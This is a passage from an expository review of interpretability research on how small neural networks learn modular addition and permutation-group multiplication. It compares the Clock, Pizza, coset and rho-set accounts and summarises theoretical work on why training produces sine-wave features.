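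The team trained 703 one-layer networks of each of four designs. Two were transformers, one with fixed attention, which Zhong's team had associated with the Pizza, and one with learned attention, which they had associated with the Clock. The other two were MLPs, one that adds the embeddings of a and b and one that concatenates them. For every neuron, the team recorded the pair of numbers that activated it most. If a neuron's phases match, the two numbers in that pair are equal.

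In both transformer designs, the pairs clustered around a = b in nearly the same way. The team compared the distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.034 between the two transformer designs, while the side-by-side MLP was 0.17 from one and 0.20 from the other. The team also analyzed a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong's team had published. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of neurons, and the plots were discs. The side-by-side MLP needed four dimensions and produced a torus. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory, but that "it does not occur naturally in practice."

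The downloaded network is the most persuasive evidence here, since it was one of the Clock's own examples and could have shown a circle. Other results in the paper fit the conclusion less well. The paper recalculates gradient symmetricity for all its networks and reports a discrepancy of 0.775 between the two transformer designs. Its own table describes this as a very strong difference, yet the paper concludes that the two designs are very close under all metrics. It also reports that some neurons in the networks with learned attention receive a wave in a + b that is already complete, so the attention heads must do a little of the multiplication. These networks seem to be mostly like Pizzas at this stage, with something added that fixed attention cannot provide.

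The paper looks for the angle sum in what the attention heads pass to the MLP layer, because in Zhong's version of the Clock, attention does the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues had placed most of the multiplication one step later, in the MLP neurons. Their formula with products described the neurons' outputs, while the simple neuron describes their inputs. Both can be right, because applying ReLU to the sum of two waves creates products of them. The disc is therefore strong evidence against Zhong's version of the Clock. It is much weaker evidence against the original account by Nanda and colleagues, although it leaves the attention heads a smaller role than that account gave them.

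A comparison by Sager and colleagues in November 2026 rules out the Pizza in the networks it tested, but does not show that they are Clocks. The team trained MLPs to add modulo 31 with more than ten learning rules, meaning different ways of turning errors into changes to the weights. Every rule that led to grokking produced networks with the same kind of waves. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, far above the Pizza range, and the team concluded that none of the networks used the Pizza. But these MLPs received the two numbers side by side, and Zhong's team had already seen very high distance irrelevance in a design of that type. A torus would also produce it, because its neurons have no preference for pairs that are close together.

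### What remains of the original account

Later work has supported most of what Nanda and colleagues reported about the embeddings and output weights. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in support of the finding that both settle into circles. But when Zhong's team applied a strict test of circularity to their one-layer transformers that had learned to add perfectly, only 34.31% passed. Among those with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% passed. In some of the networks that failed, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the team left these for later study. The debate over whether networks use the Clock or the Pizza algorithm is about the networks that passed.

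In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained one-layer MLPs on bare labels modulo 97 and found input weights that were nearly square waves, jumping between a high and a low value, instead of smooth cosines. As usual, the phase of each neuron's output weights was still the sum of its two input phases. When Swaroop replaced the weights with ideal cosines of the same frequencies and phases, accuracy on unseen pairs was 99.96%, compared with 99.98% for the real networks. In these networks, the frequencies and phases matter much more than the exact shape of the waves.

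A sum of terms cos(w(a+b−c)) also remains a good approximation of the logits. In networks with constant attention, the formula includes the Pizza's extra factor, which the doubled frequencies partly cancel. But in the networks that Sager's team trained, such terms explained between 42% and 90% of the variance in the logits, depending on the learning rule. For the two rules where the team tested the formula by itself, it still gave the right answer for every unseen pair.

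Accounts disagree about whether the network computes the angle sum by multiplying sines and cosines, as the textbook identities prescribe. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that no separate multiplication step is necessary. Each neuron adds a cosine of a to a cosine of b, with random phases, and applies ReLU. The output weights are cosines whose phase is the sum of the two input phases. As the number of neurons grows, the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1. The angle-sum identities correctly describe the neurons' combined output, but no individual neuron has to carry them out.

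### A shared algorithm or a broader description

McCracken's team define an algorithm as the strategy of the whole network, which different circuits can implement. They compare it to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections, which is the same algorithm whether the programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list. Clocks and Pizzas would then be two ways of implementing the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. This reconciles them, but possibly only because the description leaves out all their differences.

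The team's central theorem about approximate cosets is that simple neurons activate only on them. In an appendix, the team acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem, and they credit the simplicity of the proof to their "very powerful definition" of an approximate coset. An approximate coset is in effect the set of numbers around the peaks of a wave, so any neuron that has learned a wave will respond to one, and the theorem doesn't separate the accounts. The prediction about log n frequencies doesn't separate them either. Its proof assumes that the network scores candidates with a sum of cosines, the formula Nanda and colleagues had already found, and a Clock would need the same number of frequencies.

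Two of the team's findings could more easily have gone against their account. First-layer neurons might have received products of waves, but almost none did. And modulo 66, where exact cosets exist, all the designs tended to use frequencies that pick them out, which one would not expect if the Chinese Remainder Theorem were only a metaphor for what the networks do. But the team had originally expected networks to learn the exact theorem. They found that a network often learned only one frequency that fitted it, along with others that did not, and they could see no meaningful difference between the two kinds of neuron. They then widened the definition to include both. That was a reasonable response to the data, but it means the networks agree with the wider definition partly because the team changed it to fit them.

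The disc and torus account is more specific, because a circle in the first layer would have refuted it. It is good evidence that the two transformer designs share a representation. In *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues also infer from the matching geometry that Clock and Pizza circuits are equivalent. That inference goes further, since two networks can have the same representation at one layer and use it differently in the next.

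The longer paper also tries to group the side-by-side MLP, with its torus, with the other designs. It proposes that all four designs compute the same map from a torus to a circle and differ only in the intermediate stages. But placing a on one circle and b on another gives a torus, and placing their sum on a third gives the circle, so the map between them is modular addition itself. Any network that starts with circular embeddings and ends with the right point on a circle must compute this map, including a textbook Clock, so the designs agree at this level because they all solve the same problem.

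Changing how we describe a network can still reveal real structure. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) studied a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had found no small set of key frequencies in such networks. Nguyen reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithm, the power to which 3 must be raised to give each number, because multiplying two numbers adds their powers. In the new order, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons were tuned to a single frequency, compared with none in the ordinary order. A network that had not learned this structure would have looked just as disordered after the reordering. Nguyen calls the result a Clock but did not use either of the metrics that Zhong's team devised to tell a Clock from a Pizza, so the name implies more about the middle step than the evidence supports.

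*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, warns that a singular phrase like "the addition circuit" hides something important. For these networks, the right level of detail depends on the prediction. Approximate cosets are enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will learn. But they don't predict, as the Pizza formula does, that Model A would be unable to add numbers at certain distances from each other if all but one of its circles were removed.

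Swaroop's experiments include an extreme case of an abstract match. Swaroop trained some networks on data in which 30% of the answers had been replaced with wrong ones, and they got only 0.40% of unseen pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then extracted each neuron's main frequency and phases and replaced the weights with ideal waves, using square waves for the inputs and cosines for the outputs. The rebuilt networks scored 95.8%. A test on random weights ruled out the possibility that the procedure itself supplied the algorithm, so the damaged networks must have contained most of the right frequencies and phases. At that level of description, these networks that cannot add have the same algorithm as a network that adds perfectly.

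## Why training on modular addition produces sine waves

Accounts of how networks do modular addition differ on the middle step, but in nearly all of them the computation begins and ends with sines and cosines. Several teams have tried to determine whether training had to produce these waves. If it did, finding them in another network is less surprising, and the finding is easier to believe. Most of the proofs cover simpler networks than the ones researchers have analyzed, so their relevance depends on how well they extend to those networks.

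### The symmetry of the addition table

On a clock with 113 hours, moving a forward by one hour moves the answer forward by one hour, whatever b is. The addition table therefore keeps its form under such a shift. To see what this has to do with waves, take any list of 113 weights, with f(n) as the weight for the number n. Every such list is a sum of waves:

f(n) = sum over k of F(k) × e^(2πikn/113)

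Here F(k) is the amount of frequency k in the list, i is the square root of −1, and e^(iθ) is shorthand for the point at angle θ on a circle, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ. Replacing n with n + 1 gives

f(n+1) = sum over k of [e^(2πik/113) × F(k)] × e^(2πikn/113)

The shift multiplies each F(k) by a fixed phase, which rotates it by an angle of 2πk/113, without mixing frequencies. Waves are the only patterns that a shift simply multiplies by a constant. If a shift multiplies a pattern f by a constant ω, then f(n) = ωⁿ × f(0). The pattern returns to its start after 113 shifts, so ω¹¹³ = 1, and the only solutions are the phases above.

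Sines and cosines are therefore the natural coordinates for this task, because they split one problem about 113 numbers into a separate problem for each frequency. But this doesn't establish that a network will make any special use of them, since even a network that had memorised the table would have Fourier components, probably a little of every frequency. The symmetry alone doesn't explain why each neuron ends up with mostly one frequency, or why gradient descent should produce this pattern.

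### Weights written down by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave an explicit formula for the weights of a network that adds modulo p. The network has two layers, and its neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. A neuron with frequency k receives cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), where w = 2πk/p and the phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random. Squaring this gives

1 + ½cos(2wa + 2φ₁) + ½cos(2wb + 2φ₂) + cos(w(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a−b) + φ₁ − φ₂)

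Only the wave in a + b is useful. The output weight for each candidate c is cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂), and multiplying the wave by this weight produces the term ½cos(w(a+b−c)), where the phases cancel. The other terms keep a random phase, so they mostly average out over many neurons. The solution is approximate, but the error shrinks as the network gets wider. The same weights work with ReLU, but they need a wider network to get every answer right.

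Gromov then trained networks of this kind and found that their phases approximately obeyed the same rule and cancelled the unwanted terms better than random phases do. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues had needed weight decay to generalise, but these networks generalised under plain gradient descent without it, so weight decay can't be essential to the waves. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports similar periodic weights in networks that learned to add four numbers modulo 11.

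The formula shows that waves are enough to solve the task, but not that training will find them. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo p, though Gromov could not find a formula for the weights. The waves in a multiplication network became visible only when Nguyen reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithm, so finding a formula depends partly on thinking of the right coordinates.

### Why a neuron keeps one frequency

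A network can fit every pair without concentrating its weights on a few frequencies. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) constructed one in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, and proved that such solutions have a smaller *margin* than waves concentrated on single frequencies. The margin is the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest wrong logit, on the pair where that gap is smallest. Scaling up all the weights would widen the gap, so the comparison is between networks with the same total weight size. An earlier theorem, which the paper relies on, shows that the networks with the lowest loss approach the largest possible margin as the penalty on large weights shrinks to zero.

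The team's own theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, trained on every pair. If such a network has the maximum margin, each neuron's input and output weights share a single frequency. For 113 numbers the minimum is 448 neurons, so the 512 in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied would have been more than enough.

A neuron contributes more to the margin when its weights use one frequency than when they are split equally between two. Averaged over all pairs, its contribution is a sum with one term for each frequency. Each term is the product of three amplitudes, which measure how much of that frequency is in the neuron's weights for a, for b and for the answer. Splitting the weights equally between two frequencies, without changing their total size, reduces each amplitude to 1/√2 of its former value. Each product then falls to about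 0.35, and the two add up to about 0.71, compared with 1 for a single frequency.

This argument relies on the neurons squaring their input. The full theorem also relies on measuring total weight size with the unusual L2,3 norm, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up squares. Under this norm, spreading a frequency over several neurons carries no penalty, and the best network contains every frequency at least once. That would be 56 frequencies for 113 numbers, but the transformer used five. The prediction is much closer for the one-layer MLPs without a trainable embedding, which learn nearly all the available frequencies.

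Morwani's team also trained a ReLU network with an ordinary penalty to add modulo 71, and its neurons still learned single frequencies, so that part of the result seems to hold beyond the cases the proof covers. However, the theorem describes the best possible network, and gradient descent could get stuck before reaching it.

### Which frequencies win

Finding out where gradient descent goes requires following the weights during training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) does this for two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first every neuron is too small to affect the output much, so the neurons develop independently. Each neuron's weights turn fairly quickly towards the pattern that correlates best with the remaining error, while their size grows slowly. Once some neurons are large enough to affect the output noticeably, the loss drops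 sharply, and the other neurons turn towards whatever error is left.

For squaring neurons trained on every pair with a squared-error loss, the team proved that the best pattern for a small neuron is a cosine at the strongest remaining frequency. There are no other local optima, so almost any starting point leads to it. This result comes much closer to explaining why training finds waves than a theorem about the best network does. However, the team assumed that neurons of the same frequency become active together, and there is still no general proof that real gradient descent follows their simplified version.

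The strength of a frequency depends on how the numbers are encoded as inputs to the network. In this theory, each number is a shifted copy of one template list, and the network learns the template's strongest frequencies first. Other things being equal, halving a frequency's strength multiplies the minimum time before the network learns it by eight. The team tested this order on a clock with 20 hours, using a template made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves from strongest to weakest, and the timing closely matched the simplified theory.

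This prediction could have failed, but it doesn't cover the order in the networks from the earlier studies. Those networks receive bare labels, for which the template is a single 1 among zeros. Such a list contains every frequency in equal strength. The task doesn't favour any frequency either. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by 14 produces another correct addition table, and it turns the wave of frequency 1 into the wave of frequency 14. The choice among frequencies has to come from something accidental, such as the starting weights or the selection of training pairs.

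He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how the starting weights can decide it. Random weights contain a little of every frequency. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be its amplitude in the input weights, β its amplitude in the output weights, and D the difference between the output phase and the sum of the two input phases. While the weights are small,

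growth rate of α ≈ 2p × α × β × cos D

growth rate of β ≈ p × α² × cos D

and D moves towards zero. A frequency with large amplitudes and well-matched phases grows faster, and its growth speeds up the matching, so a small early lead becomes overwhelming. The team call this a lottery ticket mechanism. They proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest phase mismatch will very probably win.

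This explains why Nanda and colleagues found different key frequencies in networks with different starting weights. It doesn't explain why each network had so few, because the frequencies compete separately within each neuron. In He's main experiment, which used 512 neurons and addition modulo 23, each of the 11 possible frequencies won in at least one neuron. The theory doesn't cover what reduces the number to a handful in networks with a trainable embedding.

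The proofs again assume squaring neurons, training on every pair and small starting weights, and they cover only the period before the weights have grown much. Squaring is a fair substitute for ReLU in one respect. He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU, then swapped the activation function without retraining. The network still got every answer right with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but with x or x³ its accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing on a 23-hour clock. The network evidently depends on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, and squaring has that part too.

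The two functions differ more in training, though. Squaring often made training unstable because a few neurons outgrew the others. With ReLU, a neuron that started on one frequency also picked up traces of its multiples, and the theory predicts that their strength falls with the square of the multiple. He et al. relied on experiments to study training on only some of the pairs. When they used 75% of the pairs, the network memorised them with a noisy mixture of waves, and weight decay later removed the weaker frequencies.

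### Whether the theorists assumed the answer

After researchers found waves in trained networks, theorists rewrote the weights as waves before analysing them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, which came after the work of He and colleagues, objects to this approach. It argues that the ability of waves to represent modular addition "does not imply that the training dynamics must discover them." It also objects that He and colleagues' analysis presupposes a connection between the Fourier basis (the set of waves) and the task.

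The objection is clearly right about Gromov's formula alone. It also counts against the main theorems of He and colleagues, which start each neuron with a single frequency. Such a proof can show that the pattern survives, but not how it arose. The objection is weaker against their lottery result, which starts from a mixture of frequencies.

 

The objection is weaker against the others, because rewriting weights as waves doesn't restrict them. Morwani and colleagues considered every possible setting of the weights, and Kunin and colleagues considered every direction a small neuron could take. In both cases, the single frequencies followed from the proof. The teams used the earlier observations only to choose which coordinates to try.

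*Probability-Signature Dynamics* tries to do without that hint by starting from statistics computable before training. For each value of a, it builds a grid of how often each b occurs with each answer. In a complete addition table, the grid for a = 5 has an entry wherever the answer is b + 5, so it represents a shift by five. The paper proves that when the weights are small, the leading part of the gradient depends on the data only through these grids. Simpler statistics drop out because a alone gives no information about the answer.

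Two shifts give the same result in either order, so a theorem of linear algebra guarantees a set of patterns that every shift only multiplies by a constant. Solving for these patterns gives the sines and cosines, by the same steps as in the symmetry argument. In terms of these patterns, the gradient splits into a separate small system for each frequency, and the first frequency to grow rapidly dominates its neuron. The derivation thus explains why gradient descent respects the symmetry, which the symmetry argument did not.

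The derivation also implies that the activation function must be curved at zero, because only second-order terms remain. As expected, networks generalised poorly with a linear activation or with tanh, an S-shaped function that is nearly straight around zero. Squaring and ReLU both worked well, though the derivation doesn't strictly apply to ReLU, which has a corner at zero.

The numerical checks are encouraging but limited. The simplified gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (identical directions would give 1). The team also ran the simplified equations and real training from the same starting weights, and 93% of the neurons that settled on a frequency settled on the same one in both. However, this was on a clock with seven hours, which allows only three frequencies, and only about half of the 50 neurons settled on one.

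Applying the method to a different task, XOR, was a more demanding check. XOR compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. For the numbers from 0 to 63, the method predicts Hadamard patterns, whose values differ only in sign, instead of sine waves. Networks trained on XOR did develop neurons dominated by one such pattern. Mathematicians already knew that these patterns suit XOR, but the networks could have learned something else.

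The derivation therefore works for early training on a complete and correct table. The team don't claim that the approximation holds throughout training, and it gets worse when pairs are missing. Their bound on the variance of the resulting error is about nine times as large with 30% of the pairs, the share Nanda and colleagues used, as with 80%.

### Explanations after the fact

All of these results came after the observations. Nanda and Lieberum described the trigonometric algorithm in 2022, and Gromov cited their write-up in January 2023. Morwani's team explicitly set out to explain what Nanda and colleagues saw. The table compares the results' assumptions with the original transformer.

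| Work | What it establishes | Activation | Training pairs | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov | A solution made of waves exists | Squaring | None needed for the formula | None needed for the formula |
| Morwani and colleagues | The maximum-margin solution has one frequency per neuron | Squaring | All | Not part of the theorem |
| Kunin and colleagues | Stronger input frequencies come first | Squaring | All | Very small |
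| He and colleagues | The starting phases select each neuron's frequency | Squaring, with partial results for ReLU | All | Small, with equal amplitudes |
| *Probability-Signature Dynamics* | The early gradient separates into waves | Smooth and curved at zero | All, with an error estimate for missing pairs | Small |
| Transformer of Nanda and colleagues | Observation of five key frequencies | ReLU | 30% | Random |

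None of the theorems covers attention heads or a separate trainable embedding, so none proves that the original transformer had to learn waves. Hindsight may also have influenced their assumptions, since a theorist who knows the answer can look for a norm or a starting condition that yields it. But the mathematics of shifts is far older than neural networks, so it provides the kind of independent grounds for the match that Keynes asked for.

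Someone who knew that mathematics before 2022 would have had good reason to expect a small network that generalised on this task to use waves. They would have had much less reason to expect it to use only five frequencies, and they could not have worked out from the symmetry whether it multiplies sines and cosines or averages points on a circle.

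## Permutation groups and three readings of one network

Addition on a clock face is an example of a mathematical group, and small networks can learn other groups too. In 2023 and 2024, three teams trained networks of the same design to combine permutations, and each reached a different conclusion about how the networks do it. As with modular addition, they disagreed mainly about the middle step, where the network combines its two inputs.

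### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) notes that groups range from clock arithmetic to the "monster", which has about 10⁵³ elements.

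The permutations of n items form the symmetric group Sₙ. Each permutation is like a shuffle of a row of n cards. Combining two permutations means doing one shuffle after the other, and the order matters. Starting from 1 2 3 4, swapping the first and third cards and then reversing the row gives 4 1 2 3. Reversing the row first and then swapping the first and third cards gives 2 3 4 1.

S₄ has 24 permutations, and six of them leave card 4 last: 1234, 2134, 3214, 1324, 3124 and 2314. Doing any two of these in succession still leaves card 4 last, so the six form a smaller group inside S₄, a *subgroup*. Following each of them with the same extra permutation gives a *coset* of the subgroup. For example, if the extra permutation swaps the first and last cards, the coset contains the six arrangements with card 4 first. The cosets divide the 24 permutations into four sets of six, according to where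 card 4 ends up. Doing the extra permutation first gives a different division, according to which card ends up last.

A *representation* assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. Rotation matrices do this for clock addition. For shuffles, we can use a matrix of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row i and column j if the shuffle moves the card in place j to place i. An *irreducible* representation doesn't split into smaller ones. The 5 × 5 matrices for S₅ split into a constant part and a 4 × 4 representation called the standard representation, which is irreducible. S₅ has seven irreducible representations. The simplest useful one is the sign, which is +1 for a permutation that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number.

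### Multiplying matrices

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalises the trigonometric algorithm from clock addition to every finite group. The general version has three steps, where ρ is a representation.

1. The embeddings convert a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score of tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries.

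For the right answer, the matrix in step 3 is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. For clock addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the formula Nanda and colleagues had found, up to a factor of two.

The network they studied most closely had 128 ReLU neurons and separate embeddings for the left and right permutations. They trained it on 40% of the 14,400 pairs in S₅, and it grokked. The evidence largely resembled that of the modular addition study. Two representations, the sign and the standard one, accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part reduced the loss by 70%. Of 120 possible dimensions, the embeddings lay almost entirely within the 17 spanned by the entries of these two representations. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used only the standard representation, seven used only the sign and two never activated.

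In the standard neurons, terms of the form ρ(ab) made up 11.3% of the variance, and most of the rest depended on a or b alone. But when the team removed the standard ρ(ab) terms, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, above the 4.79 that the network would get by giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing the terms that depended on a or b alone made no difference.

This is good evidence that the hidden layer computes something equivalent to ρ(ab), but it doesn't show how. Chughtai and colleagues could trace the multiplication neuron by neuron for the sign representation, since its only values are +1 and −1. They expected the 4 × 4 case to be similar but didn't work it out.

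They then examined seven groups in two architectures and found the same algorithm in every case, though with different representations. They took this as evidence for a weak form of universality and against a strong one. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, researchers still find out which representations a network will use only after training it. It was particularly puzzling that networks trained on S₅ tended to learn the standard representation over another 4 × 4 one that would have given better performance for the same total weight.

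### Following one card at a time

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated this set-up and trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. When they plotted the values that reached each neuron before the ReLU, many neurons took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. They then checked all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 of S₆, measuring how much each neuron's values varied within cosets relative to their overall variance. For the vast majority of neurons, the lowest ratio was below one in a million. Searching so many subgroups makes a chance fit more likely, but it is unlikely to produce one this close. The measure also doesn't always find cosets, since one neuron scored 2.96 partway through training and less than 0.00001 later.

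The simplest example is a neuron that handles the sign. Its left input is +1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one, and its right input is the reverse.

| Left permutation | Right permutation | Sum of inputs | Output after ReLU | Combined permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

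If the neuron activates, the combined permutation is odd. If it doesn't, the permutation still has a one in three chance of being odd. A second neuron with all the signs reversed activates in the remaining odd cases, so the two neurons together determine whether the permutation is odd.

Other neurons track a single card. One of the team's examples tests whether two shuffles, with the right-hand one happening first by convention, together move the fifth card to the first place. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places in order. Its left input is the value of the place whose card the left shuffle moves to first place. Its right input is *minus* the value of the place to which the right shuffle sends the fifth card. If these are the same place, the inputs cancel and the fifth card has reached the first place. If the right shuffle sends the fifth card to the second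 place but the left shuffle moves the card in the fourth place to the first, the inputs sum to −2 − 2 = −4.

ReLU turns that −4 into zero, so this neuron also needs a second neuron with reversed signs. Both output zero only when the card has made that particular move. There are 25 possible moves, counting those that leave a card where it is, and knowing which occurred is enough to identify the permutation.

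### Why the first evidence fitted both readings

Stander and colleagues went through the earlier evidence point by point and confirmed that the weights concentrate on a few irreducible representations and that the logits correlate with the predicted traces. Except for the sign representation, they found no evidence of a table of matrices in the embeddings or of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer.

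Both teams could be right about the measurements, and the cards make it easier to see how. The 5 × 5 grid for the combined permutation has 25 entries, each recording whether a card made one particular move, so the grid contains the same information as the 25 switches. If a neuron's input depends only on where one card goes, that input is a weighted sum of grid entries. Chughtai's team measured how much of each weight pattern they could write as a weighted sum of matrix entries, after subtracting the average. Such a neuron gets a perfect score on that test, even if nothing in the network multiplies matrices.

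The same is true of the logits. For these grids, the trace in step 3 equals the number of cards that ab and c send to the same place, which is five for the right answer and three for an answer that is wrong by one swap. (The trace for the standard representation is one less.) A network that counts the cosets shared by ab and c will therefore produce logits that correlate with the traces. The ablations don't separate the readings either, since they remove whatever information the network has about ab, regardless of how the network computed it.

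Comparing output weights was a more discriminating test. The output weights of neurons that followed the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero between neurons for different subgroups of the same type, even though these neurons often use the same representation. This suggests that the network organises its neurons by coset. However, Stander's team could not explain why each neuron used only one representation, since most subgroups would allow a mixture. They suspected that the cause was the preference for large margins that Morwani and colleagues had studied. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since addressed the theoretical question for finite groups in general.

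To confirm their reading, Stander's team also altered the networks in some ways that should break the coset circuit and in others that should not. All the results were as expected. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the experiments on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups except itself and the identity alone, so these networks cannot be using the coset circuit.

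| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

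Every change had an effect in the same direction in both groups. The experiments could have refuted the coset reading, but passing them makes it only slightly more likely, because networks that use a different algorithm also pass them.

### One list of numbers for every neuron

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at which weighted sums of matrix entries the neurons use. They found that the weights contain a set of points, which they called a ρ-set, that the group's matrices only rearrange among themselves. For S₄, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. For the standard representation of S₅, they are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, one for each place in the row of cards.

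In terms of cards, the complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 moves, and each works much like Stander's example. The new finding is that all 25 neurons assign the *same* five numbers to the five places. When a neuron activates, it lowers the score of every candidate that includes its move, relative to the others. Adding up these reductions gives each candidate c a total penalty:

penalty for c = sum over the five cards of ReLU(number of needed place − number of actual place)

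A card's actual place is where it sits between the two shuffles. Its needed place is where it would have to sit for the second shuffle to move it to its final place under c. For the right answer, the two places are the same for every card and the penalty is zero. For a wrong answer, the needed places are the actual places in a different order. If the five numbers are all different, at least one card then has a needed number larger than its actual number, so the penalty is positive.

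Suppose a candidate would be right only if the cards in the second and fourth places had been swapped between the shuffles. With the numbers from Stander's example, one card contributes ReLU(2 − (−2)) = 4 and the other ReLU(−2 − 2) = 0, so the penalty is 4. This penalty doesn't depend on what the two shuffles were, so the right answer wins by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs.

For each permutation, this circuit only has to store the five numbers in shuffled order, so it doesn't need to store or multiply matrices. Both earlier teams missed how the neurons work together, but they had described real properties of the neurons. Wu's team proved that a weight pattern comes from a ρ-set exactly when it both uses a single representation, as Chughtai's team found, and is constant on cosets, as Stander's team found.

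The ρ-sets also help with the puzzle about the two 4 × 4 representations. The smallest ρ-set for the standard one has five points, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. The other needs ten points and 100 neurons, which is most of the hidden layer. The 6 × 6 representation, which Chughtai's team never saw in 50 runs on S₅, would need 400. This supports the reading, since nobody had designed it to explain those frequencies. But it can't be complete, because one of Chughtai's S₅ networks used four representations with only 128 neurons, and complete circuits for them would take at least 163.

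### Compact proofs

Wu's team tested their reading with a *compact proof*, a method introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The researcher turns a reading into a program that takes in a network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy, such as 95%. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy, but this is slow and requires no understanding of the network. A faster program has to take shortcuts based on the reading, and its guaranteed minimum will be close to the true accuracy only if the reading describes the weights accurately.

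Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Checking all 16.8 million inputs took about 2⁴⁷ operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A program that used part of the reading needed only 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed 95.3%. Another needed 2²¹ operations and guaranteed 70%. The guarantees drop because they must hold even if everything the reading leaves unexplained does as much damage as possible. This is a much stricter test than an ordinary ablation. In the worst case, even small unexplained errors can add up until the guarantee is worthless.

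*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes standards for judging interpretability results, notes that the method rewards accuracy and simplicity together. For permutations, Wu's program has four steps.

1. It uses the reading to build an idealised network that follows the ρ-set circuit exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer. One run is enough, because the margin is the same for every pair.
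3. For each pair, it uses the weights to calculate an upper limit on how far the real logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin exceeds that limit. The real network must get all of these right.

A false reading can weaken the guarantee but never inflate it. The team ran their fitting procedure several times on each network and kept the version with the best guarantee. This selection isn't misleading here, as it would be with most tests, because every guarantee is true regardless of how many readings the team tried first.

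They trained 100 networks on S₅, all with essentially perfect accuracy. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, not including the time needed to find the reading, while checking every pair took 2.20 seconds. For 45 of the networks, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. In theory, its speed advantage grows in proportion to the size of the group.

Neither earlier reading gave the team a useful guarantee. Their program for the coset reading never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. That reading doesn't specify which numbers a neuron assigns to the cosets and only loosely constrains the output weights, so the program had to use the worst case for both. They describe no such program for the matrix reading, which doesn't specify how the ReLU neurons multiply.

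### The networks without a strong guarantee

The other 55 networks also solve the task, so either they use a different method or the proof was too loose. When the team inspected all 100, they found 45 that did not fit their reading, and the guarantee for these was essentially zero. The remaining ten or so seemed to fit but had guarantees below 95%, presumably because the program's worst-case assumptions were too pessimistic for them.

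The 45 networks that did not fit were of two kinds. In some, the list of numbers varied from neuron to neuron. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. In others, some of the 25 pairs were missing. Wu's team speculate, but have not shown, that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the modular addition networks studied by Yip and colleagues approximate an integral.

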